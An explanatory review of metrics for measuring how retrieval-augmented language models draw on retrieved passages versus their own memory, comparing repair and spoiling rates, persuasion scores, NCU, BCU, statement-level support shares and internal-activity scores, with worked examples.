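Tests with edited passages cover only text that contradicts the model's memory. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the write-up of a conference keynote, such conflicts are rare in retrieved text. To find out what ordinary passages contribute, researchers need measures that also work when the passage and the model's memory agree.

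### The same questions with and without a passage

The simplest method is to ask the model every question twice, once with the passage and once without it, and mark both answers. A question counts as repaired if the model gets it right only with the passage, and as spoiled if the model gets it right only without it.

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, made this comparison by exact match on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 756 questions for which the passages included one containing the reference answer. (The counts are worked out from the percentages in the paper.)

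| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the passage | 97 | 69 |
| Wrong without the passage | 86 | 504 |

The repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and the spoiling rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{86}{86+504} = 14.6\%, \qquad \text{spoiling rate} = \frac{69}{69+97} = 41.6\%$$

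Exact match rose from 22.0% to 24.2%, a gain of 17 questions, although 155 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Pandey gives the gain as 4.2 points instead of 2.2. The paper's formula weights the rates of these two changes using the share of questions the model knew, but it seems to use the share for all 1,000 questions in the study (18.5%) rather than for these 756 (22.0%).

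Pandey's procedure guaranteed only that the reference string occurred in a passage, not that the passage stated the fact needed to answer the question. The low repair rate therefore doesn't mean that the model misread six out of seven useful passages.

Adding context sometimes turns a correct answer into a refusal. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was about six points more accurate with no context than with ordinary retrieved passages. It correctly answered "San Francisco 49ers" when asked without context which team Kaepernick played for, but with the passages it replied that it did not have enough information. When the passages were irrelevant, it declined to answer all 147 times. It was following instructions, because the prompt had told it to answer only from the context.

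Instructions don't fully explain how retrieved passages affect scores. Even when Pandey told a 3-billion-parameter model that it could fall back on its own knowledge, the model scored 12.5% with retrieved passages and 19.5% without them.

Training can reduce spoiling. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a training method that rewards correct answers both with and without retrieved text. On one test with misleading passages, the trained model scored 37.3% by exact match. Ordinary prompting scored 8.1% with those passages and 25.8% without them.

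### What the comparison can't show

Exact match can make a passage look more useful than it was. Suppose a model answers "JFK" from memory, then copies "John F. Kennedy" when it sees the passage. If the reference is "John F. Kennedy" and has no aliases, the question counts as repaired even though the model already knew the answer. Exact match can also make a passage look less useful than it was if the passage leads the model to write a longer answer. Pandey estimates that accepting partial matches and wordy correct answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's repair rate from 14.6% to about 21%.

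*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) gives an idea of how much knowledge strict matching can miss. Llama 3.1 70B answered one set of questions without any passage, and its F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0% when it could answer only with names from a list. Part of that gain may come from the list, since it rules out many wrong answers.

A single attempt is also a rough test of what a model knows. If a model correctly guesses "yes" without the passage and then guesses "no" with it, the question counts as spoiled, though the model may have known nothing. *KScope* (2025) uses finer categories that separate consistent knowledge from conflicting or absent knowledge. Supporting context increased the share of consistently correct knowledge on every dataset, most on HotpotQA. In some cases, it also made models more likely to guess at random.

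The questions Qwen answered correctly both times are the hardest to interpret. It may have copied all 97 answers from the passages, produced them all from memory, or done some of each. With a stronger model, this group can include most of the dataset. In *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a system answered 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions correctly from memory and 86% with retrieval. So it must have answered at least 53% correctly both times, and the comparison can't show whether those answers came from memory or the retrieved passages.

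### Persuasion and susceptibility

A passage can change how likely a model is to give each answer without changing the answer it gives. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compare probabilities. For a question *q* about a particular entity, such as a person or country, the persuasion score of a context *c* is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

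where the sum runs over all possible answers *a*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the context changes nothing. In the formal definition, *p*(*a* | *q*) is the average over all the contexts that the model might see, not its answer with no context.

The susceptibility score belongs to the question and is the average persuasion score over contexts:

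$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C,q)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Susceptibility is how much less uncertain the answer becomes, on average, once we know which context the model saw. A score of zero means the context makes no difference, and a score of *H*(*A* | *q*) means the context completely determines the answer.

Suppose a model sees one of two equally likely passages about whom the United States fought in the First World War. After the true passage, it gives "Germany" a probability of 100%. After the edited one, it gives "Germany" 20% and "Taiwan" 80%. The averages are 60% and 40%, so the persuasion score is 0.51 for the true passage and 0.33 for the edited one, using natural logarithms. The susceptibility score is 0.42. The true passage scores higher because it makes the model certain of its answer, so a high persuasion score doesn't necessarily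 mean that a passage is misleading.

Du and colleagues consider these scores more informative than the memorization ratio for two reasons. The ratio usually gives one number for a whole model, while their scores can show which contexts are persuasive and which entities a model is easily swayed about. The scores also apply when a context supports the model's memory or is unrelated to it. Another advantage is that they reflect changes too small to alter the answer. If an edited passage lowers the probability of "Germany" to 51% in one model and 99% in another, both models still answer "Germany", and the ratio counts both answers the same way.

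They tested the scores on Pythia, a family of open language models, using 122 types of question. For 59% of the types with open answers, contexts that got a 6.9-billion-parameter model to adopt their answer had significantly higher persuasion scores than contexts that left its answer unchanged. For yes/no questions, this was true of only 34% of the types, possibly because words such as "not" and "definitely" push the model towards "no" or "yes" whatever the context states.

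For 73 of the 122 types of open question, the same model was significantly less susceptible to context when the question was about a real entity than when it was about an invented one. This fits the idea that a model is harder to sway when it knows more, but the other 49 types did not show a significant difference in that direction.

Calculating the probability of every possible answer takes too much computation, so the researchers used only the next token. This can fail if two answers begin with the same token, as "New York" and "New Orleans" might. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

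### How much uncertainty a passage removes

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) looks only at the probability of the reference answer. Let *S* be the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. It is zero if the model is certain of the answer, and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Normalized Context Utilization (NCU) is the share of this uncertainty that the passage removes:

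$$\text{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}}$$

Results below 0 count as 0. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 1% to 90%, NCU is 0.98. If the probability falls from 99% to 90%, the formula gives −9.5, so NCU is 0.

The table shows averages over samples from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, with and without the lower limit.

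| Model | NCU | NCU without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.864 | 0.620 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.864 | −74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.868 | −20.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.777 | −7,779 |

The largest Qwen model is marginally ahead with the limit, but the smallest is well ahead without it. GPT-4o mini has a very large negative figure, which Or attributes to division by an initial uncertainty close to zero, so it is a poor measure of how the model reads.

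NCU is also hard to interpret when the model can answer the question without the passage. If the model gives the answer a probability close to 1 with and without the passage, NCU is close to 0, just as it would be if the model had not used the passage. A model can therefore get a lower score simply because it can answer more questions without the passage.

The paper's accuracy figures should also be read with care, because an answer counts as a success if the average probability of its tokens is above 5%. By this rule, GPT-4o mini relied on memory in 47.1% of the cases where an edited passage contradicted the true answer. But a model could give the true answer a probability of 6% and the edited one 90%, reply with the edited one, and still count as having relied on memory.

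*SCORE* (2026) measures the contribution of individual claims in the retrieved text. It removes claim *cᵢ* from the set of claims *C* and calculates how much the model's confidence *f* in its answer *a* falls:

$$\delta_i = \frac{f(a \mid q, C) - f(a \mid q, C \setminus \{c_i\})}{f(a \mid q, C)}$$

If removing a claim lowers the model's confidence from 0.8 to 0.2, the claim's relative contribution is 0.75. A claim the model used can still score zero if another claim supplies the same fact, as also happens when researchers remove evidence from multi-hop questions.

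### Using relevant text and ignoring the rest

An answer should depend on useful passages but not on irrelevant ones. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests both on three datasets: Natural Questions; CounterFact, a set of simple edited facts; and DRUID, a fact-checking dataset with evidence from the internet.

Their binary context utilisation score (BCU) gives the model a point for predicting the token that a relevant passage supports. When the passage is irrelevant, the model gets a point for repeating the prediction it made without a passage. The researchers average the scores for true and conflicting passages to measure faithfulness, and use the score for irrelevant passages to measure robustness.

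They tested 11 models with seven techniques for changing how models use context. On Natural Questions, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B had the best faithfulness score, 74.2%, but its robustness score was 46.3%. The instruction-tuned 7B version, which checked the passage's relevance and its own answer in separate steps, scored 59.1% for faithfulness and 73.3% for robustness, and no technique was best at both.

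Simple tests also made some techniques look better than they were. With the best-performing techniques, models scored almost 100% on CounterFact's conflicting passages, but the same techniques brought no comparable improvement on Natural Questions or DRUID.

Shaier and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 15 question-answering systems. The systems more affected by distracting text were usually also more likely to follow a passage that contradicted their memory. By their standard, as by CUB's, a model given an irrelevant passage should give the same answer as it does with no passage, even if that answer is wrong.

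This standard rewards consistency rather than good judgement. If a model answers from memory when it has no passage but declines when given an irrelevant one, BCU gives it no robustness points, even though declining may be safer. When the passage is true, BCU also can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

### How much of a longer answer the passage supports

A longer answer can combine facts from the passage with others from memory. One way to measure the mixture is to split the answer into simple statements and count how many the passage supports.

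Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, measured context use with WikiAtomic, a dataset made from 200 Wikipedia articles. They gave nine models between 2 and 50 simple sentences about a topic and asked them to describe the topic. GPT-4o split each response into similarly simple sentences, and an automatic system scored how well each one followed from the supplied text. Sentences that scored above 0.5 counted as contextual and the others as parametric.

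In one example, the text describes the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner with two engines. A response that repeats this and adds that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers contains two contextual facts and one parametric fact.

With 30 to 50 sentences of context, 67% of the statements were contextual and 33% parametric on average. Most models were close to this average, but with 50 sentences, 49% of the statements from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, were contextual and 51% parametric.

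These figures measure how much of a response agrees with the supplied text, but they don't show where the model got the information. The researchers chose topics that the models probably knew, and in the examples the researchers checked, answers written without any context were very similar to the articles. Many of the "contextual" statements could therefore have come from the model's memory. The "parametric" statements include anything the model invented, so the researchers checked for factual errors separately.

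*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) extends this work and makes the limitation explicit by defining contextual knowledge as whatever the input entails, without assuming anything about how the model stores that knowledge. It also reports that asking models to reason step by step did not make them rely less on parametric knowledge.

The result depends on how the evaluator decides whether a passage supports a statement. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found that language models used as evaluators usually agree with people better than counts of shared words do, as with short answers. Comparing extracted facts can miss any fact that the extraction program fails to extract.

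A short answer such as "Malfunkshun" contains only one statement to check, so the share is either 0% or 100%. Like a correct exact match, this share leaves the source of the answer in doubt.

### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to trace the source of an answer from the model's internal activity. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other parts of the text. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately, and earlier research suggests that they store much of the model's factual knowledge.

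Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a score for each of these components. For the external context score, they take the 10% of context tokens to which an attention head gives the most weight and average their internal vectors. They then compare this average, *e*, with the vector *x* of the token at the current position in the response:

$$E = \cos(e, x)$$

A high score means that the response is similar in meaning to the text the head attended to. For the parametric knowledge score, they translate the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word, once before a feed-forward layer (*q*₁) and once after it (*q*₂), and measure the difference:

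$$P = \text{JSD}(q_1 \,\|\, q_2)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. A large difference suggests that the layer added a lot of information.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for truthful responses than for responses with hallucinations, meaning here statements that the supplied text contradicts or doesn't support. Disrupting the heads that copy information, or amplifying the feed-forward layers most associated with hallucination, reduced the likelihood of truthful responses much more than doing the same to other components did.

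This is better evidence than a correlation, but it mainly shows that these components affect whether a response is truthful. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) objects that nobody had shown that the scores measure the use of context or memory. *ReDeEP* itself describes the scores as proxies.

Yeh and colleagues measure context use by replacing the retrieved documents with random ones and calculating how much the next-word probabilities change. Their measure of memory use is higher when the model's prediction of the next word settles in later layers. They tested four predictions, including that the context score should be higher with documents than without them, and all four held for all four models.

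A measure of context use needs to pass these tests, but it could score higher on average with documents and still be wrong about many individual answers. The tests also used over 65,000 tokens, enough for even a small difference to be statistically significant. Both methods are better established as hallucination detectors. LUMINA outperformed ReDeEP on three of four models on RAGTruth, a dataset with human labels for hallucinations.

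A more direct test is to change the supposed source and see whether the answer changes. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that shifts it between recalling an answer and copying one from the context, and finds that copying is easier to induce than recall. Because the researchers control the shift, the result is stronger evidence about the mechanism than a score that varies with the answers. It doesn't show which source the model used for a particular answer without this intervention.

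### When every paper has its own metric

Several of these measures have similar names, but they differ in what they count.

| Measure | What counts as memory | Matching rule | Denominator | Refusals and other answers | Check on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey: repair and spoiling rates | A correct answer without the passage | Exact match | Questions wrong (repair) or right (spoiling) without the passage | Wrong | Manual review of 96 failures, but not of the rates |
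| Or: NCU | The reference answer's probability without the passage | None, uses probabilities | Initial uncertainty about the reference | No separate category | None |
| Hagström and colleagues: BCU | The prediction without a passage | Same token | All questions with that kind of passage | Zero, unless that is the expected prediction | Similar trends in their own probability-based score |
| Tao and colleagues: contextual share | Statements that the passage doesn't entail | Entailment score of 0.5 or less | All statements in the response | Memory, unless the passage entails them | Three annotators helped to set the threshold |
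| Sun and colleagues: ReDeEP scores | Changes made by feed-forward layers | None, uses internal activity | Tokens in the response | Same as other text | Intervention, and human labels for hallucinations |

In all the human checks, annotators can judge only whether the text supports an answer, because they can't see where the answer came from.

The choice of denominator alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with and without a passage:

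| | Right both times | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 160 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| Large model | 665 | 210 | 35 | 90 |

The models rank differently on the two measures of context use. The small model gains more accuracy, 36 points compared with 17.5 for the large model, but the large model has the higher repair rate. It repairs 210 of its 300 wrong answers (70%), while the small model repairs 400 of 800 (50%). The large model has less accuracy to gain because it already answered 70% of the questions correctly without the context.

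Leaving out refusals can reverse the order again. The small model got 400 questions wrong both times. If it refused to answer 300 of them when it had the passage, and the large model never refused, leaving out refusals would raise the small model's repair rate to 400 out of 500, or 80%, while the large model's would stay at 70%. Readers can make these calculations if a paper reports all four counts and the number of refusals in each group.
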